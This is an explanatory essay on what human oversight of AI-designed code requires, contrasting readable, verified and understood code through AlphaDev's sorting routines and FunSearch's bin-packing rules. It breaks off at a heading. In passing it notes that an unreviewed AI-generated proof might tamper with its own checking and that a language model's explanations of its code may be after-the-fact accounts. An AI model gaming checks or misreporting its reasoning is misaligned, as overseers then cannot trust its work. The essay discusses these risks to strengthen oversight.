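# Readable, Verified or Understood: What Human Oversight of AI-Designed AI Systems Requires

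## What it means for code to be readable, verified or understood

Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes, tests and improves parts of AI systems, which are computer programs. An AI-designed AI system is one for which AI devised at least part of the architecture, training method or supporting code. Overseers are the people still responsible for approving, correcting or stopping such a system or its development. An overseer who receives new code needs a reason to accept it. The overseer may have read the code, a computer may have proved something about it, or a colleague may be able to explain why it works. Any one of these can be true without the others, although all three tend to be true when one careful person writes a short program, and people ordinarily call them all "knowing what the code does".

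Code is readable when a competent person can follow what each line does. An examiner can test this by pointing at a line and asking the person to restate it in plain words. Code is verified when a machine-checked proof, or a check of every possible input, shows that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Anyone claiming that code is verified must produce the specification along with the checked proof or the record of the complete check, because without the specification no one can tell what was proved. Code is understood when people can say why the design works, predict when it will fail, and change it without breaking it. Testing this takes longer, because they must predict the code's behaviour in a case nobody has run, justify a design choice against an alternative, and make a requested change safely.

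A proof about code remains valid no matter who examines it, but a company's understanding of the code depends on the people it has at the time and can be lost when they leave.

### One small function

The function below, in the programming language Java, takes a whole number of 32 bits and returns another. Its name is deliberately uninformative.

```
int f(int x) {
    int m = x >> 31;
    return (x + m) ^ m;
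}
```

A Java programmer can paraphrase both working lines. The first shifts the bits of x to the right by 31 places, which fills every position with a copy of the leftmost bit, and stores the result as m. The second adds m to x, then flips each bit of the sum wherever m has a 1. A programmer can give this complete and correct account without knowing what f is for.

The function f computes the absolute value of x, its distance from zero, without using an *if*. Nayuki's *Some bit-twiddling functions explained* proves this in a few steps. Computers normally store whole numbers in two's complement, in which the leftmost bit is 1 for negative numbers and flipping every bit of a number n gives −n − 1. If x is zero or positive, m is 0, so the second line adds nothing, flips nothing and returns x. If x is negative, m consists of 32 ones, which represents −1. The second line then computes x − 1 and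 flips all its bits, which gives −(x − 1) − 1, or −x. For example, if x is −5, the sum is −6, and flipping its bits gives 5.

For one input, f returns a negative result. Thirty-two bits hold the numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the most negative number has no positive counterpart, and f returns it unchanged. Java's absolute value function does the same, as Nayuki points out. *Bit Twiddling Hacks* (Anderson, 1997), a well-known collection of such tricks, records that a reader complained about this case in December 2007. The version there now treats the result as a number that cannot be negative, so the same 32 bits mean +2,147,483,648.

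The code doesn't contain the facts needed to justify its design. The obvious version, "if x is negative return −x, otherwise return x", is easier to read, but an *if* can make the processor guess which way the program will go, and a wrong guess wastes time. The branch-free form can therefore be faster on machines where branching is slow, according to Anderson. Whether it is faster depends on the chip. *Absolute value of an integer* reports that a close variant of f took about 2 processor cycles per number on an Intel Core 2, compared with 1.5 for the built-in function. On a Core i7, the variant was faster, at 1.75 cycles compared with 2.

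Speed may not have been the reason. Cryptographic code often has to take the same time for every input, because differences in timing can leak a secret key, and Nayuki used similar tricks in a Bitcoin library for this reason. The reason could also have been legal. The expression (x ^ m) − m does the same job as f, but Sun Microsystems obtained a US patent on it in 2000 (one of Anderson's correspondents thought the patent probably invalid), and a cautious programmer might have chosen f's form to avoid it. A program's design rationale is the set of reasons it has the form it does, and at least three rationales fit these two lines. A maintainer who assumes that the reason was speed, and puts the *if* back because a new chip handles branches quickly, could open a security hole.

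Suppose somebody then asks for a 64-bit version, and the maintainer changes only the type of the numbers. The shift should also change from 31 to 63. If it stays at 31, the function still gives right answers for numbers between roughly minus two billion and plus two billion, so a quick trial turns up nothing wrong, but for 3,000,000,001 it returns 3,000,000,003.

### Specifications, proofs and checks

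Whether f is verified depends on the specification, which states what f should do. If the specification is "return the distance of x from zero", f fails for one of its 4,294,967,296 possible inputs. If it is "return x when x is not negative, and otherwise 0 − x in 32-bit arithmetic", f meets it for every input. Both sound like "absolute value", so a person could want the first and get a proof of the second. This difference between what is specified and what people wanted is called a specification gap.

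An exhaustive check runs the program on every possible input and compares each answer with the specification. A modern computer can do this for f in seconds. At a billion cases a second, the same check would take about 585 years for a function of two 32-bit numbers, so the method suits only small pieces of code. By May 2005 Randal Bryant, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had put almost all of the code in Anderson's collection through a verification system, and Anderson had tested the rest on all possible inputs on a 32-bit machine.

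A formal proof covers all inputs at once, through steps that each follow from explicit rules. A proof assistant is software that checks those steps. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, says that Lean, a widely used proof assistant, can establish that somebody has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

Outcome tests, including benchmarks for AI systems, measure performance on chosen examples and prove nothing about others. The botched 64-bit function would pass a million such tests with small numbers. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes a passing test as evidence about the behaviour it exercises, and a proof as evidence within a model and a set of assumptions.

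Those assumptions include a trusted base, the software and hardware that must work correctly for a verification result to hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base for this operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices), which has a machine-checked proof. The list includes about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and the correct behaviour of any device that can write to memory directly. On some processors, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, no longer has to be trusted because an automatic tool checks its output. No proof can rule out a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory.

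The trusted base needs more care when a proof's author might cheat, and the Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. It recommends that a trusted party write the theorem statement in a separate file, and that a tool check the proof against that statement in an isolated environment, using several independent checkers. This protects against a proof that tampers with the checking, but not against a mistake the human author made in the theorem statement.

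### The eight combinations

Each property can be present or absent, so there are eight cases. "Understood" here means that some people can currently pass the examination in prediction, justification and change.

| Readable | Verified | Understood | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | f, with a complete check against its 32-bit specification and a maintainer who knows why it has no *if* |
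| yes | yes | no | The same f and the same check, after that maintainer has left and nobody knows whether the reason was speed or secrecy |
| yes | no | yes | A small firm's booking software, with ordinary tests, whose authors still work there |
| yes | no | no | A payroll spreadsheet that multiplies by 1.07 for a reason nobody remembers |
| no | yes | yes | The seL4 kernel as machine code: a tool has checked it against the source, and its developers know the design |
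| no | yes | no | No everyday case; in engineering, a long instruction sequence from a superoptimizer (a program that searches for the shortest or fastest instructions for a job) with a proof of equivalence and no explanation |
| no | no | yes | The compressed script behind a web page, whose developers keep a legible original |
| no | no | no | An old accounting program that still runs, though its source code and its authors are gone |

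The top two rows contain the same code and the same evidence. Only the staff has changed.

### Naur's account of what programmers know

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur based his view of programming on that difference. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. A person who has the theory of an activity can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

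In Naur's main case, group A had written a compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had a contract with group A for the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B sent its proposed extensions to group A for review. Several major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Group A saw this at once and could offer simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

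Group B could read the code, had every document, and wanted to get it right, but its members could not reliably change the program well. This is one story, which Naur experienced or heard from people close to it, and there was no comparison group. Still, it separates understanding a program from having its code and documents, since both groups had those.

Naur then gives three ways in which the programmer's knowledge exceeds the documentation. The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and which parts of the world the program leaves out. The programmer can also say why each part is what it is, and can respond to a demand for change by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. The examination for "understood" is closely based on these abilities. Justification and safe change come directly from Naur, and prediction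 is a practical test of whether someone knows how the program corresponds to the world. For example, someone who knows that f relies on numbers having 32 bits can say what will happen when they have 64.

Naur also makes the stronger claim that nobody could write the theory down. In his view, a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory dissolves, even if it still runs and gives useful results, and reviving it from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". This looks false for code as short as f. Nayuki's explanation is a written theory of two lines of code, and a reader who works through it can pass most of the examination.

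The dispute continues for larger programs and now involves AI. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) concludes from Naur that a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, cannot learn the theory, so building and retaining it is left entirely to the human programmer. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) gives the text a much larger role. In one of its examples, a program computes a radiation dose. A comment beside one constant gives the date of the measurement behind it, and a test repeats the measurement and fails if the treatment machine has drifted. The comment and test record design rationale where the next reader will find it. But the example also uses a single coefficient where real planning systems use whole tables, and the reader learns this from the caption, not from the code.

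Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes the shared understanding held by people from the goals and reasons recorded in documents, tests and specifications. Her example is a student team in a course on building software products, at a time when generative AI lets small teams work very fast. In week eight, simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not written the reasons down. Storey adds that no single person has to understand a whole system, as long as the team collectively understands enough to change it safely, and that reasons not recorded at the time of a decision can be impossible to recover later.

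### Program search, and code without an author

Anderson got this form of the function f from Peter Kankowski, who took the idea from the output of Microsoft's C++ compiler. So a machine produced the trick first. But a compiler applies rules that its programmers wrote, and a reader could at least try to ask them to explain the trick.

Program search removes that possibility. It automatically generates and scores many candidate programs and keeps the best. Google Cloud describes this cycle in AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. Language models, AI systems that generate text and code, write variants of a starting program. An evaluator scores the variants, a selection step picks which ones to combine and alter further, and the models use the scores to produce the next batch. People supply the starting program and decide what the score measures. They can explain those choices, but the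 search determines the form of the winning program.

A complete log of the search would show which earlier programs the winning program came from, but not why it contains a particular constant. Variants with that constant may have scored better than the alternatives the search happened to try, or the constant may have arrived together with another change that raised the score. Luck also affects what a search finds. In FunSearch, an earlier system of the same type, only 4 of 140 independent runs reached its best-known mathematical result, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026).

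Anyone can ask the language model to explain the code, but Dykstra warns that such explanations may be after-the-fact accounts that do not match the process behind the output. They are hypotheses to test, like any other reader's explanations. By Naur's standard, a program produced by a search starts in the same state the old compiler ended up in, with a text but no team that holds its theory. Anyone who wants the theory has to build it to fit the existing code, which Naur considered difficult, frustrating and slow.

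### What AI now designs in AI systems

Some of this code is already inside AI systems. An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts a model's internal numbers, and an automated search found one called Lion. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes it as compact and human-readable, but raises the question of whether a rule found by searching on small tasks will carry over to full-scale training. AlphaEvolve made a low-level matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, Google DeepMind (2025) reported. The same system has since worked on neural network building blocks, generating artificial training data and safety measures for advanced models, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It also proposed a circuit for Google's AI chips that Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called "so counterintuitive yet efficient"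 that it was built into the silicon.

Agents do much of the routine work around such designs. At OpenAI, they write research and infrastructure code and monitor training runs, while people set priorities and decide whether to deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models, according to OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reported in November in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

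An overseer might want code to be readable, verified or understood for different purposes. A reviewer of readable code can notice a line that shouldn't be there, such as one that switches off a log. Verified code comes with a proof, which gives the overseer assurance about inputs that no tester tried. When a laboratory wants to use an optimizer on a model a hundred times larger than any it has trained, it helps to have someone who understands why the optimizer worked on the smaller ones.

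## AlphaDev's sorting code: short, checkable and explained

Program search is older than language models. Superoptimizers, which look for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions for a job, date back at least to the 1970s, according to an answer on Computer Science Stack Exchange (2023). The answer credits Henry Massalin with coining the name in 1987 and building the first system that searched exhaustively. Massalin made this practical by allowing only a small subset of the processor's instructions. For many years, developers tuned GCC, a widely used compiler, with tricks found by a later program called GNU superopt.

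Suppose the job is to compute an absolute value. An exhaustive superoptimizer tries every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on. It first runs each candidate on a few inputs, say −5, 0 and 7, which quickly eliminates nearly all of them. A candidate that survives may still be wrong for an input nobody tried, so it needs an equivalence check. Many systems do this with a solver that either proves the candidate gives the right answer for every input or produces an input for which it doesn't. The superoptimizer can add that input to its tests and continue searching.

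The number of candidate programs grows very quickly with program length. For a program that sorts three numbers with one spare register (a storage slot inside the processor), Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, allow four kinds of instruction, each acting on a pair of the four registers. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 choices at each step, and about 7 × 10^19 programs of 11 instructions. Stochastic superoptimizers sample programs rather than trying them all. They make random changes to a program, such as swapping two instructions, and usually keep a change if it improves a score that combines errors with length or speed.

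### How AlphaDev searched

DeepMind's AlphaDev used a trained neural network to choose the instructions in a sorting program. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues set the task up as a single-player game in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). The player starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per turn. The network receives the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after the program has run on test inputs. It proposes next instructions and estimates how well the game will end, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. DeepMind had used the same method for chess and Go.

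AlphaDev's reward had one part for correct outputs and one for speed. For programs without branches, the researchers could reward shortness, because length and running time were almost perfectly correlated. For a routine that sorts any list of up to five numbers, which needs branches, the correlation was −0.68. Longer programs tended to be faster, so the researchers measured running time on real machines instead.

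AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Its program for four numbers had 28, the same as the human version, and its program for five had 42 instead of 46. In the worst case, AlphaDev explored 12 million programs, while a stochastic superoptimizer explored 31 trillion. But when the researchers started the superoptimizer from a good existing program, it matched AlphaDev on all three tasks with less computation.

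The sorting programs were unusually easy to check because they only copy and compare numbers. The inputs (5, 2, 9) and (40, 7, 88) have the same order pattern, so a program takes the same steps on both, and if it sorts one it sorts the other. Three numbers have 13 order patterns: six with all numbers different, six with exactly two equal, and one with all three equal. Mankowitz and colleagues ran every candidate on one input for each pattern, which amounts to checking every possible input. Running all 2^96 possible inputs of three 32-bit numbers would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion a second. At one test per pattern, four numbers need 75 tests and five need 541.

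### The swap move

The human version was a sorting network, a fixed series of comparators that each put the smaller of two numbers first. To sort three numbers, the network compares the second with the third, then the first with the third, then the first with the second. In machine code, each comparator takes four instructions: one comparison, two conditional copies, and one plain copy that saves a value before another overwrites it. Three comparators take 12 instructions. Three loads from memory and three stores back bring the total to 18.

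AlphaDev's program leaves out one of the plain copies. Let A, B and C be the three numbers after the first comparator, so that B is at most C. The remaining two comparators have to put the smallest number, min(A, B, C), in first place. Since B is at most C, min(A, B, C) = min(A, B). Mankowitz and colleagues call this omission the swap move.

The listing below shows those two comparators before the change, with one instruction per line. It follows programmer zeux's (2023) runnable copy of the paper's figure. P, Q and R start with the values A, B and C, and S is spare.

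```
S = R
compare P with R
if greater:  R = P
if less:     S = P
P = S                 (the shorter version omits this line)
compare S with Q
if greater:  P = Q
if greater:  Q = S
```

After four lines, R holds the larger of A and C, and S holds the smaller. The longer version copies S into P before the last comparison, while the shorter version leaves A in P.

The shorter version depends on the first comparator. Given (3, 2, 1) directly, the longer version returns (1, 2, 3), but the shorter one returns (3, 2, 3) and loses the 1. When the first comparator is included, it swaps the 2 and the 1 before these lines run, and the result is (1, 2, 3). The C++ standard library has a separate function for this step, with a comment stating the precondition. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, reprints the function and complains that DeepMind's paper and blog post never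 mentioned that the listing was only part of a sorting routine.

### An error with equal numbers

Commenters on Computer Science Stack Exchange pointed out another problem with the shorter listing in the paper. It turns (2, 1, 1) into (2, 1, 2) because one instruction copies only "if greater" when it should copy "if greater or equal". The code that DeepMind contributed to the C++ library handles this input correctly. In the trace below, x, y and z are the library function's three values and t is its spare variable. The first comparator changes nothing because the two 1s are already in order.

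| Step | Shorter printed listing | C++ library |
|---|---|---|
| Start | P = 2, Q = 1, R = 1 | x = 2, y = 1, z = 1 |
| Put the smaller of first and third in the spare | S = 1 | t = 1 |
| Put the larger of the two in third place | R = 2 | z = 2 |
| Make the last comparison | Is S greater than Q? No | Is t less than y? No |
| Act on the "no" | P stays 2, Q stays 1 | x becomes y, which is 1; y becomes t, which is 1 |
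| Result | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |

A short argument covers the other inputs. The printed listing leaves A in first place whenever S is at most B, which is wrong only if A is greater than B. In that case S must be C, so C is at most B. The first comparator already ensured that B is at most C, so B and C are equal. The listing fails exactly when the second and third numbers are equal and the first is larger, which is one of the 13 possible order patterns. The library function leaves A in first place only when t is less than B. Since C is never less than B, t must be A, so A is the smallest. Otherwise A and C are both at least B, and the function correctly puts B first.

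The 17-instruction program that Mankowitz and colleagues published in their supplement also sorts (2, 1, 1) correctly. It compares A itself with the smaller of the other two numbers, so a tie doesn't cause an error. The mistake was in the figure that people drew to explain the discovery.

The error is easy to miss because "if greater" is correct in the longer version, where P already holds S, which equals Q in a tie, so the copy makes no difference. Deleting the earlier line makes the "if greater" line wrong even though it is unchanged. A reader who compares the two versions sees one deletion and a sound reason for it, since min(A, B, C) does equal min(A, B). To find the error, the reader has to notice that the code chooses between A and B by comparing B with S.

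Running the code doesn't reveal the error if the test numbers are all different. The listing correctly sorts all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. zeux invites readers to delete the line from a program that tests only (3, 1, 2). Even a million random triples of 32-bit numbers would have about a 1 in 8,600 chance of including a failure, because the second and third numbers are almost never equal.

Ullrich and Hack made the corresponding theoretical mistake. They argue that a program of this type is correct for all inputs if it sorts every ordering of distinct numbers. But putting an ordinary first comparator before the shorter printed listing gives an 11-instruction program in their instruction set that passes this test and fails on (2, 1, 1).

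Tests with many equal numbers can miss errors that occur when the numbers are distinct. A sorting network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts everything, a classic theorem called the zero-one principle. Testing those sequences would catch the error in the printed listing, which turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 1). But the principle doesn't hold for machine code in general, because comparing and copying are separate instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s but not (4, 3, 2, 1). They proved that the principle holds under a certain condition, and used this result to search for programs that sort six, seven and eight numbers.

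### Whether the code was the shortest, or faster

Mankowitz and colleagues also said they had proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three numbers. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) soon presented a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program that has no branches and uses a small table to look up where each number goes. The original claim can still be true for a restricted set of instructions, but it didn't state the restriction.

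Neri's 15-instruction program was also missing a condition, and Neri later added a note that it works only for non-negative numbers. Its comparisons treat the 32 bits as an unsigned number, so −1 counts as 4,294,967,295.

Later work by Ullrich and Hack stated the rules more explicitly, allowing only copies, comparisons and two kinds of conditional copy. They found 5,602 programs of the minimum length for sorting three numbers. That minimum is 11 instructions, or 17 with loads and stores, which matches AlphaDev's program. Some of the 5,602 may fail on equal numbers because of the gap in their test. Their lower bounds still hold for these instructions, because any program that fails the weaker test also fails the full one. For four numbers, a two-week search found no program of 19 instructions, so the minimum is 20. Their fastest method found a program for five numbers in 11 minutes on an ordinary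 laptop, while AlphaDev took roughly 17 hours on specialised hardware.

*An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) counts comparators instead of instructions. It proves that sorting networks need at least 35 comparators for 11 numbers and 39 for 12. The search for 11 numbers took under five hours and produced 93 gigabytes of output, which was used to build a certificate that a separate program could check.

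Language models can also propose faster code. Mankowitz and colleagues describe how Shypula and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on pairs of slow and fast assembly programs and then improved it with reinforcement learning. Code proposed this way needs the same equivalence check as any other superoptimizer's output, and the check becomes harder as the programs grow.

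No proof covers the speed of AlphaDev's code, so people have to measure it on each machine. DeepMind reported that the new library routines made sorting up to 70% faster for five numbers and about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000. The detailed results for 262,144 numbers range from 2.8% less time to 1.2% more, depending on the processor and the type of number.

Little of this gain seems to come from the swap move. zeux deleted the copy and measured no change on an AMD processor. Ullrich and Hack explain that modern processors carry out such copies by relabelling registers, which takes almost no work. A critic on Hacker News attributed the 70% to the fact that the library previously had no branch-free routine, though people already knew how to write one. Mankowitz and colleagues, however, credit both the branch-free code and the swap move. Neri found that AlphaDev's program took 6% to 29%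 longer than a plain C version that compiles to 18 instructions.

The benefit also depends on the surrounding program. When Justine removed the short routines from a sorting function, the function ran about 7% faster. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports a speedup of about 1.25 times for quicksort on 10,000 random numbers in the best configuration, and a smaller one on larger arrays.

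### Proving compiled sorting code correct

Trying every order pattern works only for a handful of numbers. The sorting library djbsort (2026) comes with tools that prove its compiled code correct for much longer arrays. An array of 1,024 32-bit numbers has 2^32,768 possible values, too many to test one by one.

For a given array length, the first tool traces the machine code with symbols in place of numbers and lists every operation. The second tool tries to rewrite this list until it contains only "min" and "max" operations, using a file of rules. One rule replaces "not (S ≤ T)" with "T < S". If someone had written "T ≤ S" by mistake, the rule would fail only for equal values, as the printed AlphaDev listing does, and random tests would almost never reveal the error. A separate script therefore uses a solver to check the rules for all values at various number sizes.

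Once only min and max remain, the zero-one principle applies. Suppose the program puts 27 before 18 in its output. If we replace every input of 27 or more with 1 and every smaller one with 0, min and max work the same way on the new numbers, so the program now puts a 1 before a 0. So if the program sorts any array incorrectly, it also sorts some array of 0s and 1s incorrectly.

That still leaves 2^1,024 arrays to test. The third tool splits the program into steps that each merge two sorted lists, and checks each step separately. A sorted list of three 0s and 1s can take only four forms, and one of five only six forms, so 24 tests are enough to check a step that merges them. If the tests can also use larger numbers, four are enough, including one that merges 0, 1, 7 with 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. On a large server, the tools checked four implementations at every length from 0 to 1,024 in 71 minutes,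 and all 4,100 checks succeeded.

Because the tools examine machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler, but people still have to trust the tools and the mathematical argument that a few tests cover every case. People can get that argument wrong, as Ullrich and Hack did. djbsort's documentation notes that a 1987 paper on merging gave one test too few, and cites a correct set from 2007.

A check can reject correct code. When the developers first tried the tools on code for 32-bit ARM processors, the check rejected a correct routine for 64-bit numbers. The compiler had split each 64-bit operation into 32-bit pieces, and the rules didn't match the result to min and max. The developers had to work out what the pieces did and add rules for them before the tools could verify the code automatically.

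### Why sorting was a favourable case

People could read, verify and understand AlphaDev's sorting code partly because it was so short. A person can trace 17 instructions on paper in a few minutes. DeepMind's engineers also translated the machine code into C++ before offering it to the library. For sorting five numbers, they chose a 43-instruction program over a 42-instruction one because it gave more efficient C++. They made the swap move a separate function, which Justine's C translation of their code uses once to sort three numbers and three times to sort five. The swap move passes the test for understanding because people can explain why it works, state exactly when the printed version fails, and reuse it safely.

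AlphaDev's routine for up to four numbers also has a simple explanation. The human-written version checks how many numbers there are and then calls a separate sorting network for two, three or four. If there are more than two numbers, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three and then, if there is a fourth, inserts it in the right place.

The specification was just as short. Ullrich and Hack state it in two conditions: the output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, a program that always returned (0, 0, 0) would pass. Together, the conditions allow only one correct output for each input, which leaves almost no room for a specification gap about the result.

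AlphaDev's other tasks didn't all have these advantages. Mankowitz and colleagues also had it write a routine that decodes numbers from a common data format, rewarding correct answers on 80 examples covering common uses. The result was about three times as fast as the human version, but the 80 examples were only an outcome test. AlphaDev also worked on hash functions, which turn data into short numbers that should rarely coincide. These have no single correct output to check. A person on Hacker News who claimed to have reviewed the work wrote that the new hash function "almost passed" a standard test suite, and that the team decided this was good enough to try in production.

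## FunSearch's bin-packing rules: readable code that experts struggled to explain

Like AlphaDev's hash functions, a rule for packing bins has no single correct output. The task is to fit items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In online bin packing, each item has to go into a bin as soon as it arrives, before anyone knows what will come next. Companies face this problem when they cut materials to order or assign jobs to computers. People can easily check that a rule never overfills a bin, but the number of bins it uses depends on the items, so they compare rules by running them on samples.

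Many simple rules are priority functions, which score each bin when an item arrives. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. BestFit favours the bin that would have the least space left, WorstFit favours the bin in use that would have the most space left, and FirstFit takes the first bin with enough room. All three open an empty bin only when the item fits nowhere else.

### How FunSearch evolved a rule

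In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch, Google DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, to look for better priority functions. They wrote a fixed program that feeds in the items, gets scores from the priority function and counts the bins. The language model could rewrite only the priority function, and the search started from BestFit.

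Each prompt contained two earlier functions, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by the heading of an empty version 2 for the model to fill in. FunSearch discarded the new function if it crashed or gave invalid output. It kept several separate populations of functions so that the search wouldn't settle too early on one idea. Every four hours it replaced the worse half of the populations, starting each new one from a good function in a surviving population. The published results took about a million samples from the model.

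Two of the resulting rules are known as c12 and c14. FunSearch evolved c12 on sequences of 120 items, with sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. It evolved c14 on sequences of 5,000 items with bins of capacity 100. Those items' sizes followed a Weibull distribution, with most near 40 and only about 8% smaller than 20.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound on the number needed. On the largest Weibull test, with 100,000 items, BestFit used 3.79% more and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. The gap was smaller on items with evenly spread sizes. BestFit used 5.81% more and FunSearch's rule 5.30% more on the shortest sequences, and 4.94% and 2.47% more on the longest. These tests measure outcomes and don't show how the rules would do on items of other sizes.

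The researchers also reported that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning clearly easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. Their best evidence came from a mathematical problem in which reading the code helped them get a better result. FunSearch had written a program that builds a large collection of strings of twelve digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The researchers noticed that the code treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and they then checked that rotating the digits within any group left the collection unchanged. By searching only for collections with this symmetry, they could handle strings of 24 digits, and they raised a lower bound that mathematicians had been trying to improve, from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

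Romera-Paredes and colleagues described a strategy shared by several of the bin-packing rules. These rules put an item into the fullest available bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise usually choose a bin that would leave more space. This avoids small gaps that are unlikely to be filled.

### Rule c12 could be explained from its code

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025; revised June 2026) examines the rules in detail. Rule c12 is a list of eleven *if* branches that test only how much space a bin would have left.

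| Space left after placing the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives. A bin with 45 units free would have 5 left, so it scores 2. A bin with 55 units free would have 15 left and scores 0.97. An empty bin would have 110 left and scores 0.99. The item goes into the bin with 45 units free. If that bin weren't there, c12 would open the empty bin, whereas BestFit would use the one with 55 units free.

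No item is smaller than 20, so nothing that arrives later can fit into a leftover of 15. If c12 leaves the 55 units free, a later item of 52 might nearly fill them, or items of 20 and 35 might fill them exactly. But more bins then stay partly full until a good match arrives. This approach only helps if enough items arrive, and Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 did worse than BestFit on sequences of fewer than 90 items.

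They also found that five of the eleven branches do nothing useful. An empty bin always scores 0.99, so a bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left can never win, and its exact score doesn't matter. There is no reason why a leftover of 9 scores 0.9 and a leftover of 12 scores 0.95, though someone reading the code might look for one.

Herrmann and Pallez tested their explanation by building a simpler rule from it. It uses BestFit if the item would leave some bin with no more than about 7 units of free space, and otherwise uses FirstFit among bins that would have more than 21 units left. On 1,000 sequences of 500 items, the simpler rule used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases and never differed by more than one bin. Both rules used about 2% fewer bins than BestFit.

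### Rule c14 could not

Rule c14 is much shorter. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) prints it in full. Let *s* be the size of the new item, *f* the free space in a bin, and *m* the most free space in any bin. The rule's four lines then do the following:

1. Give each bin the score (*m* − *f*)²/*s* + *f*²/*s*² + *f*²/*s*³.
2. Make the score negative for every bin with more space than the item needs.
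3. From each bin's score, subtract the score that line 2 left for the bin before it in the list. The first bin keeps its score.
4. Hand back the scores.

The first line gives high scores to bins that are nearly full. After the second line, only a perfect fit has a positive score. If the function stopped there, it would use a perfect fit when there was one and otherwise open a new bin.

A programmer can restate all of this, but it is hard to see why the bin next to it should make a bin more attractive. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and the two bins in use have 50 and 70 units free. The arithmetic below shows which bin c14 chooses when the program lists those two bins in each order, followed by two empty ones.

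| Free space, in list order | Scores after the second line | Scores after the third line | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70, 100, 100 | −64.1, −25.6, −6.4, −6.4 | −64.1, 38.5, 19.2, 0 | The bin with 70 free |
| 70, 50, 100, 100 | −25.6, −64.1, −6.4, −6.4 | −25.6, −38.5, 57.7, 0 | An empty bin |

The item and the bins are the same in both rows, but c14 makes a different decision.

Herrmann and Pallez, who work on scheduling algorithms, say that at the third line they could no longer interpret the rule from its code, so they turned to experiments. They had noticed that a bin tends to score well if it is fairly empty or the bin before it is fairly full, which suggested a comparison with WorstFit. They ran c14 on 50,000 items and recorded where WorstFit would have put each one.

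When c14 and WorstFit both used a bin that already held something, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would not have. Herrmann and Pallez found that c14 tended to do this when even the emptiest bin in use would have less than about 20 units of space left after taking the item, although neither 20 nor 21 appears in the code.

They summarised c14 in three steps. It takes a perfect fit if there is one. Otherwise it uses WorstFit, provided that the chosen bin would have more than 20 units left. If no bin would, it opens a new one. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that this summary is only approximate. In the example above, the bin with 70 units free would have 30 left. Under the summary, c14 would therefore use that bin whatever the order of the list, but in the second row it does not.

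The threshold makes sense for the same reason as in c12. Few items are smaller than 20, so a gap smaller than that will probably stay empty. But Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to find it, and they published only the experiments that worked. They concluded that they had studied c14 as they would have studied a program whose code they couldn't see.

They had similar trouble with a rule from Evolution of Heuristics, a later system that has the language model describe each idea in words as well as write the code. The descriptions don't guarantee an explanation. In the code that Herrmann and Pallez reprint, one line is commented as a penalty for large bins, but it adds 0.5 to the score of a bin that would have a lot of space left, which makes that bin more likely to be chosen.

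### Predicting the result

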